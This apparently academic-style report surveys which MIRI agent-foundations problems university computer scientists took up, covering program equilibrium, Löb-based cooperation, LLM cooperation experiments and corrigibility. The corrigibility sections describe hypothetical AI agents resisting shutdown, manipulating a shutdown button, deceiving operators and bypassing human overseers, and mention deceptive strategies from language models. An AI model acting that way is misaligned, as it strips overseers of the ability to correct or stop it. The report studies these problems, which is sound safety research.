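# Which agent foundations problems academic computer scientists adopted and which they ignored

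## The problem list and what counts as adoption

Agent foundations is mathematical research on how an idealized agent should reason and decide, intended as groundwork for AI safety. An agent here is any system that picks actions in pursuit of a goal. It is idealized in that researchers may assume it has unlimited time or memory when that simplifies the question. Most of the field's problems come from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in Berkeley, California, outside the university system, which began publishing them in 2013. University computer scientists have since written a good deal about some closely related questions, such as what happens when two programs can read each other's code before they play a game, but very little about others, such as how an agent could come to trust a successor smarter than itself.

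### MIRI's agenda

*Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) is the standard statement of the problems. Both authors worked at MIRI, which announced the paper that December in *Our new technical research agenda overview* (2014), along with six supporting papers on the separate topics. The paper was originally titled *Aligning Superintelligence with Human Interests*. MIRI renamed it in 2016 to distinguish it from a second agenda, on machine-learning systems, and it appeared in a Springer anthology in 2017. From July 2016, even MIRI gave only about half of its research time to the original list and the rest to the machine-learning agenda, as it explained in *New paper* (2016).

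Soares and Fallenstein start their case for the list with a worry about testing. They expect that a system smarter than people would have incentives to acquire resources and resist correction, whatever its goal in almost all cases, and they doubt that good behaviour in trials would rule this out. Their example is a genetic algorithm given the task of building an oscillator. It turned the tracks on its circuit board into a makeshift radio and amplified signals from nearby computers. The algorithm would not have found this solution on a simulated board containing only the parts that seemed relevant.

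Soares and Fallenstein wanted a precise statement of the problem the system is supposed to solve, in addition to testing. Their model was chess, where Claude Shannon described perfect play in 1950 in terms of game trees and backtracking. No machine can build the full tree, but without the idea of one it is hard to say why any practical shortcut should work. They hoped to do for general intelligence what Shannon had done for chess.

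The agenda selects problems by four tests. A problem had to be tractable now, uncrowded, useful for safe systems in particular, and unsuitable for handing over to AI systems later. The agenda leaves out program verification, which it considers crucial, because an active community already worked on it. Low academic interest in 2014 was therefore a condition for inclusion and should not be read as a judgment of the problems' merit. This report needs to explain why academics have since taken up some of the problems and not others.

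### What is on the list

The agenda names fifteen problems, fourteen technical and one philosophical. Eight of them fall under what MIRI calls highly reliable agent design.

Two of the problems concern an agent's model of the world. In the classic theory of induction, which Ray Solomonoff published in 1964, a predictor is outside its environment and guesses the next bit. *Naturalized induction* is the problem of defining this task for a predictor that is part of its environment. *Ontology identification* is the problem of preserving an agent's goal when its theory of the world changes. For example, if an agent's goal is to make diamonds, and "diamond" is defined as a certain arrangement of atoms, the agent needs a way to identify diamonds in a model built from quantum physics.

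Two more problems belong to decision theory. A deterministic agent will take exactly one action, so the alternatives it considers will never happen. The *theory of counterfactuals* problem is to work out how the agent should evaluate those alternatives and pick the best action. *Logical counterfactuals* are the hardest part, because if the agent imagines a fixed piece of code giving a different output, it should also imagine the output changing in every other program that runs the same code.

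Logical uncertainty is uncertainty about facts that follow from what a reasoner knows but take too much computation to work out. A reasoner may have the complete plans of a Rube Goldberg machine and still not know which chute the ball will come out of. The agenda's questions here are how a limited reasoner can approximate sensible probabilities over whole theories of logic (*impossible possibilities*) and which probabilities it should start from (*logical priors*).

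*Vingean reflection*, named after the novelist Vernor Vinge, means reasoning reliably about an agent more capable than oneself without predicting its individual actions. The *Löbian obstacle* arises when both the reasoner and that agent rely on formal proof.

Of the remaining seven problems, three concern error and four concern goals. *Corrigibility* is the property of a system that does not resist being corrected or shut down. *Utility indifference* is narrower and requires a utility function that changes on demand while giving the agent no reason to cause or prevent the change. *Domesticity* is an incentive to have little impact on the world. The problems about goals are how to build world-models at several levels of detail, how to identify what the training data leave ambiguous, how to model the human operator so that preferences can be inferred from the model, and the philosophical problem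 of what to do when uncertain about what one ought to do.

Soares and Fallenstein admit that some people see decision theory and logical uncertainty as general AI theory with no special bearing on safety. They reply that such theory would help most with safe systems. For an academic with no interest in superintelligence, that generality is almost a reason to work on these problems.

Five years later, two other MIRI researchers, Demski and Garrabrant (2019), reorganized the list in *Embedded Agency* around one idea, that an agent is part of the world it acts on. They contrast Alexei, who plays a video game, with Emmy, who lives inside the world she is trying to change. Alexei sees the game only through the screen, acts on it only through the controller, and can hold all of it in his head. Emmy is smaller than her world and made of the same stuff, and it may contain copies of her.

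Existing theory describes Alexei fairly well, but nothing comparable exists for Emmy. The theory's best-known model is AIXI, by the computer scientist Marcus Hutter, which considers every computable environment, gives a program of length ℓ the weight 2^(−ℓ), and takes the action with the highest expected reward. But AIXI is uncomputable, so it can never be part of an environment it considers.

Demski and Garrabrant sort the problems an embedded agent faces under four headings. Decision theory keeps its own heading, and logical uncertainty moves under *embedded world-models*. *Robust delegation* covers Vingean reflection, corrigibility and value learning. *Subsystem alignment* is a new heading for the risk that an agent's search for solutions produces a smaller optimizer with different goals. They call the result largely a refactoring of the 2014 agenda, which seems right. Their stated motive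 changes more than the list does, since they present the problems as an intellectual puzzle and leave most of the safety argument to other papers.

### Games, predictors and proofs

Three pieces of theory recur throughout this work. The first is the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect without seeing the other's choice. Conitzer and Oesterheld (2023), in *Foundations of Cooperative AI*, use these payoffs, with the row player's listed first:

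| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **Defect** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

Whatever the other player does, a player scores exactly one point more by defecting. Both therefore defect and get 1 point each, although both would prefer 3. Mutual defection is the game's only Nash equilibrium, meaning a set of choices from which no player gains by changing only their own choice.

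If the opponent is a perfect copy of the player, running the same code, the only possible outcomes are 3 each or 1 each, and cooperation looks sensible. Whether it is sensible depends on one's decision theory. Under evidential decision theory, an agent chooses the action with the highest expected payoff conditional on taking it. Under causal decision theory, an agent considers only what the action causes. A causal theorist therefore argues that defecting still earns the extra point, because the player's cooperation does not cause the copy to cooperate.

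The copy can be imperfect. Suppose it matches the player's choice with probability *p*. An evidential theorist then values cooperation at 3*p* and defection at *p* + 4(1 − *p*), and so cooperates when *p* exceeds two thirds. At 98 per cent, a figure Soares and Fallenstein raise as a puzzle, the values are 2.94 and 1.06. A causal theorist defects whatever the value of *p*.

Newcomb's problem, which Robert Nozick brought into philosophy in 1969, produces the same split with one player and a predictor. In the usual version, a clear box holds $1,000. An opaque box holds $1,000,000 if the predictor predicted that the player would take only that box, and nothing if it predicted that the player would take both. The prediction is made before the player chooses and is right 99 per cent of the time. An evidential agent takes only the opaque box, because the expected value of doing so is $990,000, compared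 with $11,000 for taking both. A causal agent takes both, because its choice cannot change what is in the opaque box and the clear box adds $1,000 in either case.

MIRI's researchers thought causal decision theory gets such cases wrong and looked for a replacement. One candidate was updateless decision theory (UDT), Wei Dai's proposal that an agent should follow the policy that looked best before it received its observations.

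Löb's theorem comes from logic. Fix a formal system such as Peano arithmetic, the usual axioms for the whole numbers, and write □P for "the system proves P". Martin Löb showed in 1955 that if the system proves "□P implies P", then it already proves P:

□(□P → P) → □P

By Löb's theorem, a consistent system can prove "if P is provable, then P is true" only for those P that it can prove anyway, even though the statement seems like one that any sound system should be able to prove for every P. For example, a system that could prove "if 0 = 1 is provable, then 0 = 1" could also prove that 0 = 1, and so would be inconsistent. An agent that acts on proofs therefore cannot prove in general that its own proofs are trustworthy, or that those of a successor that reasons in the same way are. The theorem can also be used to show that a sentence is provable. Let H be the sentence "H is provable". Then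 "if H is provable, then H is true" holds by construction, so H is provable, and therefore true. Programs that look for proofs about each other can use the same effect.

### What counts as adoption

A problem counts as adopted when university groups other than the one that posed it repeatedly publish peer-reviewed work on it. Preprints and forum threads do not count. Papers written jointly with the group that posed the problem are harder to classify. In 2016, Jan Leike, who wrote his doctoral thesis at the Australian National University, published a paper with MIRI's Jessica Taylor and Benya Fallenstein on how players in a game can learn about one another without ruling out the truth from the start. The paper was peer-reviewed and Leike came from a university, but because his coauthors were from MIRI, the paper on its own is evidence of collaboration rather than adoption.

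Even with that definition, "adopted" covers at least three different histories:

- Direct adoption: academics take a problem from MIRI's list and work on it as stated.
- A shared problem: the question has an academic history of its own, and safety researchers joined it later.
- An altered problem: academics keep the concern and change the question, usually into one that their existing tools can answer.

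Readers can partly check which is which against the 2014 agenda. Here is how it treats seven problems that come up in discussions of academic uptake.

| Problem | Place in the 2014 agenda |
|---|---|
| Cooperation between programs | One result, cited as progress on counterfactuals; "program equilibrium" occurs only in that paper's title |
| Incentives and the off switch | Two named problems, corrigibility and utility indifference |
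| Imperfect recall | None |
| Bounded rationality | Two named problems, both under logical uncertainty |
| Tiling agents | The substance is there, under Vingean reflection; the word "tiling" occurs only in cited titles |
| Logical counterfactuals | A named problem |
| Reflective stability | Not named; Demski and Garrabrant name it in 2019, as a harder version of the tiling problem |

Academic computer scientists and MIRI share the problem of program equilibrium, a stable outcome of a game in which players submit programs that can read each other's source code. Conitzer and Oesterheld trace its simplest form to work from 1984 and 1988, long before MIRI had an agenda. They also credit later researchers connected to MIRI with more robust versions, so ideas have moved in both directions.

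Imperfect recall fits the word "adopted" even less well. *Imperfect-Recall Games* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) studies agents that forget information they once held, a standard topic in game theory. The agenda discusses copies of an agent, and an agent that cannot tell which copy it is faces a similar difficulty, but nobody took the problem from MIRI's list.

Corrigibility comes closest to direct adoption. MIRI's researchers put the term on the agenda, and Ryan Carey and Tom Everitt analysed several variants of it in a peer-reviewed 2023 conference paper, which the Causal Incentives Working Group lists among its own. Much of the related work changes the question. Soares and Fallenstein wanted preferences under which an agent neither seeks nor avoids its off switch. In *Agent Incentives*, Everitt, Carey and colleagues instead ask what one can infer about an agent's incentives from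 its causal influence diagram, a causal graph with nodes for decisions and utilities.

### The university groups

Four groups account for most of the academic work near MIRI's list.

- The Foundations of Cooperative AI Lab (FOCAL) at Carnegie Mellon University, under Vincent Conitzer, wants a game theory fit for advanced AI agents, as he explains in a profile for the Future of Life Institute. ML Anthology, an index of machine-learning papers, has him and Caspar Oesterheld as co-authors on program equilibrium in 2025 and on imperfect recall in 2024.
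- The causal incentives researchers work in Oxford, in London and at Google DeepMind. FHI, the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, names Carey, then on its staff, and DeepMind's Everitt as the founders. By the time of a tutorial by Carey, Fox and Everitt (2023) the members also included people at Imperial, King's and University College London.
- The Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley, around Stuart Russell, has mostly worked on how a machine can learn what a person wants while helping them, and on whether such a machine would accept correction.
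- Marcus Hutter's group at the Australian National University has carried on the study of AIXI, which Hutter introduced in 2000, before he joined the university. He also co-wrote some of the earlier work on probabilities for logical sentences. The agenda took part of its starting material from him, so the influence ran largely towards MIRI.

The causal incentives researchers don't quite fit the definition, because *Agent Incentives* has five authors and four of them list DeepMind as an affiliation. "University groups" has to include mixed teams like this one, or the count would leave out one of the most productive lines of work.

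"Ignored" also needs a careful definition. Rice and Manheim (2022), in *Arguments about Highly Reliable Agent Designs*, find that none of the disciplines concerned has embraced or fully evaluated the agenda, but that several of its topics are active research areas in philosophy, mathematics and computer science. Decision theory is the obvious example. Philosophers have argued over Newcomb's problem for half a century, mostly about the causal and evidential answers, while MIRI's researchers have worked almost entirely on a newer theory of their own, which the field has neglected. Outside professors did review several of MIRI's papers in detail. For tiling agents, logical counterfactuals and reflective stability, the defensible claim is only that few university groups have published on these problems as MIRI posed them, and fewer still have published a second paper.

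## Cooperation between programs that read each other's code

Academic computer scientists adopted cooperation between programs more readily than any other problem near MIRI's list, partly because the research began in universities. In the ordinary prisoner's dilemma, a player cannot make its choice depend on the other player's. *Program Equilibrium* (Tennenholtz, 2004) made this possible by letting players submit programs that read each other's code.

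Under the usual payoffs in this literature, which differ slightly from Conitzer and Oesterheld's, each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the cooperator gets 0.

### Programs that cooperate with exact copies

Moshe Tennenholtz, of the Technion, proposed a program that compares its own text with the opponent's, cooperates if they are identical and defects if they differ. If both players submit it, both programs cooperate and each player gets 2. A player who switches to any other program causes the opponent's program to defect, and so gets at most 1. Neither player can gain by switching, so the pair is a program equilibrium.

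Tennenholtz then extended the result to every finite game. Each player has a *threat point*, the lowest payoff the others can hold it to when it responds as well as it can. Any combination of strategies that gives every player at least its threat point is the outcome of some program equilibrium. To reach that outcome, everyone submits the same program, which plays the agreed strategies if all the texts match and otherwise punishes whoever deviated. Economists call results of this kind folk theorems and already had them for games that the same players repeat many times, but Tennenholtz's result needs only a single round.

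This approach is weak because it compares text. Two programs that do exactly the same thing defect against each other if one has an extra comment, or if one is written in Python and the other in C++. A programmer could add a list of approved opponents, but would have to work out in advance which programs belong on it.

In *Program equilibrium* (2011), van der Hoek, Witteveen and Wooldridge sought a sounder basis for cooperation by looking for fixed points, which are pairs of actions that satisfy the conditions in both programs at once. But two programs that each copy the other have two fixed points, mutual cooperation and mutual defection, and some other pairs of programs have none. The method doesn't tell a program what to do in either case.

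### Cooperation by proof

*Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014), which began at a MIRI workshop in April 2013, replaced the comparison of program texts with a search for proofs. Its simplest program, FairBot, cooperates if it finds a proof in Peano arithmetic that its opponent cooperates with it, and defects otherwise. As long as Peano arithmetic proves only true statements, FairBot never cooperates with a program that defects against it.

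It is much less obvious what two FairBots do when they meet. Each one's cooperation depends on a proof about the other, and both mutual cooperation and mutual defection look consistent. Löb's theorem settles the matter in favour of cooperation, as Vladimir Slepnev first showed in an unpublished draft. Let A be the sentence "the first FairBot cooperates with the second" and B the sentence "the second FairBot cooperates with the first". Peano arithmetic can carry out the following argument:

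1. Each FairBot cooperates if there is a proof that the other does, so □A → B and □B → A.
2. A proof of "A and B" yields a proof of A and a proof of B, so □(A and B) → (□A and □B).
3. Together these give □(A and B) → (A and B).
4. By Löb's theorem, Peano arithmetic then proves "A and B".

Two FairBots cooperate regardless of how each is written, even if they are in different programming languages. Many pairs also cooperate when they search for proofs in different formal systems.

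FairBot also cooperates with a program that always cooperates, so it gets a payoff of 2 when it could have gotten 3 by defecting. Barasz and colleagues consider this a flaw. They point out that one can describe a person with a cold as playing a prisoner's dilemma against the virus, but nobody feels obliged to cooperate by infecting friends in return for the virus not mutating into something worse. Their improved program, PrudentBot, cooperates only if it can prove both that the opponent cooperates with PrudentBot and that the opponent defects against a program that always defects. PrudentBot cooperates with FairBot and with copies of itself, and it defects against the program that always cooperates.

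FairBot defects against a constant defector because no proof of the defector's cooperation exists. Proving that no such proof exists requires assuming that Peano arithmetic is consistent, which Peano arithmetic cannot itself prove. PrudentBot therefore uses a stronger system, Peano arithmetic with its consistency as an extra axiom, for the proof about the constant defector.

No program, including PrudentBot, is the best possible, because for any program somebody could write an opponent that cooperates with everyone except that program. Barasz and colleagues claimed only to have shown that this kind of cooperation is possible in principle. They assumed a perfectly reliable exchange of source code and allowed searches that might take impossibly long.

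Their FairBot searches through infinitely many proofs. They stated that a version with a cap on proof length would behave the same way if the cap were high enough. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (Critch 2016) worked out the details. Andrew Critch, then at MIRI, defined a FairBot that checks proofs of up to *k* characters and defects if none of them shows that the opponent cooperates. Two such programs cooperate if *k* is high enough, but the dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists he asked all either expected defection or gave an invalid argument for cooperation. Defection may seem likely because each search appears to depend on the other's result, so both would reach the cap without finding a proof.

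Löb's original theorem doesn't exclude this, since it places no limit on the proof's length, but Critch's version does exclude it. Let p(*k*) be a statement about the number *k*. Suppose the system proves, for every *k*, that if p(*k*) has a proof of at most f(*k*) characters, then p(*k*) is true. If f grows fast enough, the system proves p(*k*) for every *k* above some threshold.

The required growth rate of f depends on how much longer a proof becomes when the system has to verify, in its own language, that the proof exists. Critch expects proof length to grow roughly linearly for practical theorem provers, in which case f only has to grow faster than the logarithm of *k*. For two FairBots, p(*k*) is the statement that they cooperate when the cap is *k*, and f(*k*) is *k*, so the condition holds easily.

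Critch then dropped the requirement that the programs be alike. Two programs cooperate if each cooperates whenever it finds a proof that the other does, provided their limits on proof length are high enough and increase with the length of the opponent's code. The *Journal of Symbolic Logic* published a version of the work in 2019. The theorem gives no figure for how high the limits must be, so it doesn't show that a real machine could search proofs of the required length.

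### Cooperation by simulation

A proof-based program also has to prove something about its opponent. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024) object in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* that this may be difficult or impossible if the opponent is a large neural network. Running the network is much easier, but Barasz and colleagues had rejected the idea of having each program run the other because two such programs would never finish.

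*Robust program equilibrium* (Oesterheld, 2018) stops the regress with a small change. The program cooperates with some small probability ε. Otherwise it runs the opponent's program, with itself as the opponent, and copies the resulting action. When two copies meet, each level of simulation has a chance ε of being the last, so the chain ends with probability 1, after an average of (1 − ε)/ε simulations, or nine when ε = 0.1. The innermost copy cooperates, the copy that ran it does the same, and so on outwards, so both players get 2.

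Now replace one copy with a program that always defects. With probability ε it meets a cooperator and gets 3, and with probability 1 − ε it meets a defector and gets 1:

3ε + 1(1 − ε) = 1 + 2ε

Cooperating would have earned 2, so always defecting does worse whenever ε is below 1/2. Defecting only some of the time doesn't help. A program that defects with probability *q* gains *q* from its own defections, but it makes Oesterheld's program defect with probability (1 − ε)*q*, and each of those defections lowers its payoff by 2. The net change is *q*(2ε − 1), which is negative for ε below 1/2.

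Oesterheld compares his program to tit for tat, the strategy for repeated games that starts by cooperating and then copies the opponent's last move. More generally, he shows how to convert strategies for the repeated version of a two-player game into programs for a single round, and proves that the programs inherit properties of the strategies. Jessica Taylor, whom Oesterheld cites, had already described a closely related program in an online comment. Her program uses an oracle that supplies the opponent's probability of cooperating.

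Programs that prove and programs that simulate can also cooperate with each other. Oesterheld discussed this in *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (2022). His program either cooperates outright or copies FairBot when the two meet. If FairBot finds a proof that the program cooperates, FairBot cooperates, and so does the program. This implication is itself provable, so by Löb's theorem the program's cooperation is provable, and both cooperate. Like FairBot, his program also cooperates with unconditional cooperators. He discussed ways to avoid this in an interview on AXRP, a podcast about AI safety research (episode *49*, 2026).

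### More players and the limits of simulation

With three players, Oesterheld's program may never halt. If it runs both opponents, each simulation can start two more, and for small ε the simulations usually never end. At ε = 0.1, the chance that they end is one in nine. *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2023) solved this with a shared source of randomness that makes all the programs stop at the same depth. It also extended the approach to players with private information.

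Cooper and colleagues built the stopping rule into the programs. Each program reads a sequence of random numbers and counts how many come before the first one below ε. This count sets the program's position in an imaginary repeated game. At position zero, it acts immediately. At any later position, it first runs all the programs with the start of the random sequence cut off, which puts them at earlier positions, and then responds to the resulting history of moves. The programs must store the results of finished simulations, because otherwise the expected running time is infinite for small ε.

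Programs that all read the same random sequence can sustain any achievable outcome that gives every player more than their threat point, but if each program reads its own sequence, they cannot sustain some of these outcomes. Cooper and colleagues show this with three pirates who have 30 gold pieces. If all three cooperate, each gets 10. A lone defector gets 14 and leaves the cooperators with nothing. Pirates can also hire lawyers, and if two of them do, everyone gets 9 whatever the third does.

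Each pirate's threat point is at most 9, so a shared random sequence lets the programs sustain payoffs of 10 each. Without one, a pirate can profit by defecting with probability 3/4. The other two programs each detect the defection in their simulations at most 3/4 of the time, and because their random numbers are independent, often only one of them detects it and hires a lawyer, which isn't enough. The defecting pirate averages 10.75 if the others respond with lawyers and about 10.66 if they respond by defecting.

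Cooper and colleagues prove that, without shared randomness and under a mild condition about halting, no programs that use one another's code only by running it can sustain 10 each, although Tennenholtz's exact-copy programs can. Researchers therefore lost some outcomes when they replaced the fragile comparison of texts with simulation. Exactly which outcomes simulation can support is still an open question.

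Vojtěch Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer have studied games in which players can run simulations directly. In their 2023 version, only one player can simulate the other, with a deduction from its payoff for doing so. In a 2024 version, the players have a device that simulates a round between them, and the simulated players may have the device too. This again gives a full folk theorem, according to Cooper and colleagues.

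A trust game from Cooper and colleagues shows how much one-sided simulation can do. The first player has $3 and can keep it or send it to the second player. If sent, the money doubles to $6, and the second player can keep it all or return $4. Without simulation, the second player would keep everything, so the first sends nothing.

The first player's program can run the second player's program and send the money only if the run ends with a fair split. One run is not enough, because a second player who is greedy with probability *q* averages (1 − *q*)(2 + 4*q*) dollars, which reaches $2.25 at *q* = 1/4, more than the $2 from always being fair. With two independent runs, both of which must end fairly, the average is (1 − *q*)²(2 + 4*q*), which is never above $2. Fairness is then a best reply, and the first player ends up with $4 instead of $3.

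Oesterheld and Conitzer have also considered people who delegate a game to agents without being able to predict how the agents will play it. A *safe Pareto improvement* is a change to the delegates' instructions that leaves no party worse off, however the delegates would have played under the old instructions. For example, two delegates bargaining over territory might end up in a destructive fight. Their principals could tell them to bargain exactly as before, but to replace any fight with a much less harmful contest that gives each side the same chance of winning. The outcome changes only if the delegates would have fought, in which case both sides avoid the damage. This works only if the delegates do bargain as before, because a delegate that bargains harder when fights are less harmful could leave its principal worse off.

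### Experiments with language models

Language models can now write the programs for these games. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) had models submit programs instead of actions, both in pairs and in evolving populations, and tested how well models could predict and classify what a program does. Some of the resulting strategies were cooperative, some maximized payoff and some were deceptive, so readable code does not by itself produce cooperation. Researchers also still use the proof-based work. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) uses Löb's theorem in an appendix to prove that two FairBots cooperate.

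FOCAL's own large experiment with language models leaves source code out. Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CoopEval*, tested six models from 2024 and 2025 on the prisoner's dilemma and three related games: a traveller's dilemma, a trust game and a three-player public goods game. They told each model to maximize its own points. The models played each game as it stands and then with one of four additions:

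- Repetition: the same players meet again with probability 0.8 after each round and can see the last three rounds.
- Reputation: players change partners each round and can see a partner's recent history, in one variant with the histories of that partner's earlier partners as well.
- Mediation: players can hand their move to a mediator, whose published plan depends on who else has done so.
- Contracts: players can agree to pay one another depending on the actions they take.

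The models proposed the mediators and contracts themselves and voted on them. Tewolde and colleagues ran every combination of models three times, which produced more than 50,000 decisions. They scaled the results so that 0 is the payoff when everyone defects and 1 is the payoff when everyone cooperates. They also simulated a form of selection in which models with higher payoffs made up a growing share of the population.

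| Addition to the game | Average score, equal mix of models | Average score after selection |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Reputation, with partners' partners | 0.23 | not computed |
| Reputation, partner only | 0.32 | not computed |
| Repetition | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| Mediation | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Contracts | 0.80 | 1.00 |

In the unmodified games, every model except GPT-4o, the oldest of the six, defected almost all the time. The variation in scores among the additions matters more for program equilibrium. Tewolde and colleagues prove that repetition, mediation, contracts and the fuller form of reputation can all sustain cooperation in equilibrium, but the scores for these four range from 0.23 to 0.80. Their theorem, like the folk theorems for programs, shows that a cooperative equilibrium exists but doesn't rule out one where everybody defects. The scores after selection are encouraging,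 but they come from competition among just six models, with no new strategies entering.

Mediation is the closest of the four to program equilibrium, since a mediator with a published plan is in effect a program that everyone can read. But its score is not a reliable forecast for programs that read each other, because a mediator only has to check which players have delegated to it.

### Why academics could take it up

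Tennenholtz had defined program equilibrium nine years before MIRI's workshop, and several groups in computer science and economics, including van der Hoek and colleagues, had already built on it. Barasz and colleagues could therefore present FairBot as the answer to a known weakness in an existing construction. They ended with open problems stated in the same terms, including games with more than two players and reasoning with probabilities instead of proofs. A decade later, Cooper and colleagues used simulation to work on versions of both.

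Some researchers brought the problem with them into academia. Emery Cooper began the work on simulation-based programs at the Center on Long-Term Risk, a non-profit concerned with conflict between AI systems, and published it from Carnegie Mellon. The work meets the definition of adoption, but it is weaker evidence that the problem attracts academics with no prior interest in AI safety.

The solution concept probably did most to help academics adopt the problem, because it let them avoid MIRI's dispute with causal decision theory. Critch illustrates the dispute with two FairBots in separate rooms, about to print their answers. The causal argument for defecting against a copy also applies to them, but Critch replies that it is logically impossible to defect against a FairBot that cooperates, and that causal decision theory therefore needs rethinking.

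In program equilibrium, players make their choice before the programs run, when they decide which program to submit. The opponent's program reads the submission, so the choice has an ordinary causal effect on what the opponent does. A causal decision theorist can therefore accept all the theorems about FairBot and its successors, and a game theorist can prove more of them without taking a position on Newcomb's problem.

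## Causal diagrams, incentives and the off switch

Unlike program equilibrium, corrigibility was studied at MIRI before universities took it up. *Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) posed the problem at a workshop of the AAAI conference on AI, and within two years computer scientists at Berkeley had published their own version. However, Stuart Armstrong, who co-wrote *Corrigibility* with three others, worked at Oxford, and the main technique the paper examined was his.

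### The 2015 problem

An agent that maximizes a utility function U will usually score higher on U if it keeps running, so it has a reason to stop people from switching it off. Knowing that its programmers meant to give it a different goal doesn't remove this reason, because U is still what it maximizes. Soares and colleagues studied the crudest form of correction, a shutdown button, and asked for a utility function with five properties:

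1. The agent has an incentive to shut down if someone presses the button.
2. It has no incentive to prevent anyone from pressing the button.
3. It has no incentive to press the button itself or to get somebody else to press it.
4. It has an incentive to build subagents and successors only insofar as they also obey shutdown commands.
5. Otherwise, it maximizes its normal utility function, U_N.

In their model the agent acts, the programmers press the button or don't, and the agent acts again. The programmers supply U_N, a first and possibly mistaken attempt at stating their goals, and U_S, which rewards shutting down.

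Combining the two functions is hard. Suppose normal operation is worth 10 to the agent and the programmers will press the button with probability 1/2. If shutdown is worth 0, the agent expects 5 and would give up almost 5 to disable the button. If shutdown is worth 20, the agent does best by getting the programmers to press the button, even if it has to alarm them. The agent has no preference only if shutdown is worth exactly 10, and the value required changes whenever the agent's prospects do.

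Utility indifference adjusts the figure automatically. Armstrong (2010), in *Utility indifference*, imagined a person guarding an AI with a finger on a detonator. The AI would simply try to take control of the detonator, so he looked for a way to make it indifferent. In the 2015 version, an agent that took the action *a* and then sees the button pressed receives U_S plus a correction:

f(*a*) = E[U_N | not pressed; *a*] − E[U_S | pressed; *a*]

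The agent then expects the same utility whether or not anyone presses the button. The correction doesn't depend on the agent's second action, so after a press the agent still does best by shutting down, which satisfies the first property. But before the press, the agent behaves exactly as if it were certain that nobody will press the button, so it fails to satisfy three of the other properties.

The fourth property fails first. Soares and colleagues describe an agent that writes the control software for heavy machinery on a building site. Making the machines obey a shutdown signal would take a little extra effort, and an agent that plans as if no signal will come won't make that effort. A large penalty in U_S for runaway machines doesn't help, because the correction increases to cancel it.

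The example for the second and third properties is a coin toss that gives the agent a utility of 10 on heads and 0 on tails. Watching the toss has an expected utility of 5. The agent could instead build a small arm that presses the button on tails. The button would stay unpressed only if the coin landed heads, so the expected utility given no press is 10, and the agent builds the arm. By the same reasoning, it would dismantle an arm that presses the button on heads.

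Soares and colleagues also doubted two other remedies, both of which academics later developed. One is to penalize deception and interference with the button. An agent that still gains by deceiving people would then search for methods that the definition of deception doesn't cover. They compared adding such a penalty to adding a refrigerating element to a toaster that burns bread.

The other remedy is to make the agent uncertain about its utility function, but such an agent may still resist correction. Their example is an agent built to maximize people's inner satisfaction without knowing what produces it. The agent would want to learn whether opiates or stimulants work better, but it would resist programmers who tried to stop it from drugging people. This is because it is uncertain only about how to satisfy people, and the mistake is in the goal of maximizing their satisfaction.

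### The off-switch game

In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) turned the second remedy into a theorem. All four authors were at Berkeley, and IJCAI, a leading AI conference, published the paper in 2017. Their robot tries to maximize the human's utility without knowing exactly what that utility is. It is considering an action worth *u* to the human and has three moves. It can act at once, bypassing the human; switch itself off, which is worth 0; or defer, which means announcing the action and leaving the human free to switch the robot off.

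Suppose *u* is +10 with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4, and the human knows which.

| Robot's move | If *u* = +10 | If *u* = −10 | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act at once | 10 | −10 | 2 |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Defer | 10 | 0 | 6 |

A rational human blocks the action exactly when it is harmful. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that deferring to such a human is therefore never worse than the alternatives, and is strictly better if the robot thinks *u* could be either positive or negative. The reasoning is the same as for free information, which can't make a rational decision-maker worse off in expectation.

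But if the human chooses wrongly with probability *e*, deferring is worth 6 − 10*e*, which is better than acting only when *e* is below 0.4. With these payoffs, the human has to be wrong less often than the robot's own best guess. A robot that is 95 per cent sure of +10 defers only if the human errs less than 5 per cent of the time, and a robot that is completely sure won't defer if there is any chance of human error. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use a subtler model, in which people err less when more is at stake, and find the same trade-off. They don't think deference is always desirable, and give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which shouldn't offer the toddler an off switch.

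Designers can't solve this by making the robot as uncertain as possible, because it would then have no basis for choosing which action to propose. The loss in usefulness grows with the number of actions available.

Further work on the game soon followed. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017), by Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues including Marcus Hutter and Tom Everitt, remodelled it so that nature first draws the value of the action. In *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025), the robot estimates the human's utilities from a signal. The robot never disables the switch if the human is fully rational, but if the human's rationality is limited, the robot keeps the switch only if the robot is uncertain.

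### Carey's objection

The theorem depends on the robot's beliefs being right. Carey made this objection in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017), with MIRI funding, some years before his work with Everitt on shutdown. CIRL, cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, is the Berkeley group's general model of a robot that helps a person whose goals it has to infer.

In the example above, suppose the robot is wrongly certain that *u* is +10. It expects 10 from acting and slightly less from deferring to a human who occasionally makes mistakes, so it bypasses the human. Bypassing the human lowers the true expected value from nearly 6 to 2. An off switch is meant for cases where the designers made a mistake, but this mistake removes the robot's reason to leave the switch alone.

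Carey's own cases use a programming error. The robot chooses between a safe option worth 1 and a risky option worth either 2 or −50 with equal probability. The human knows the risky option's value and advises the robot. In one game in ten, a sign error makes the robot value the −50 outcome at +54, so it takes the risky option whatever the human says. The error coincides with the −50 outcome in 5 per cent of games, which lowers the average payoff by 2.5. The other games yield at most 2 each, so the average is negative whatever the human does.

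Letting the human order a shutdown after the robot has chosen changes nothing, because the faulty robot ignores the order. If the designers hard-code obedience, the human can secure an average of 0.9. But the human loses this too if the robot can take a route on which nobody can give the order.

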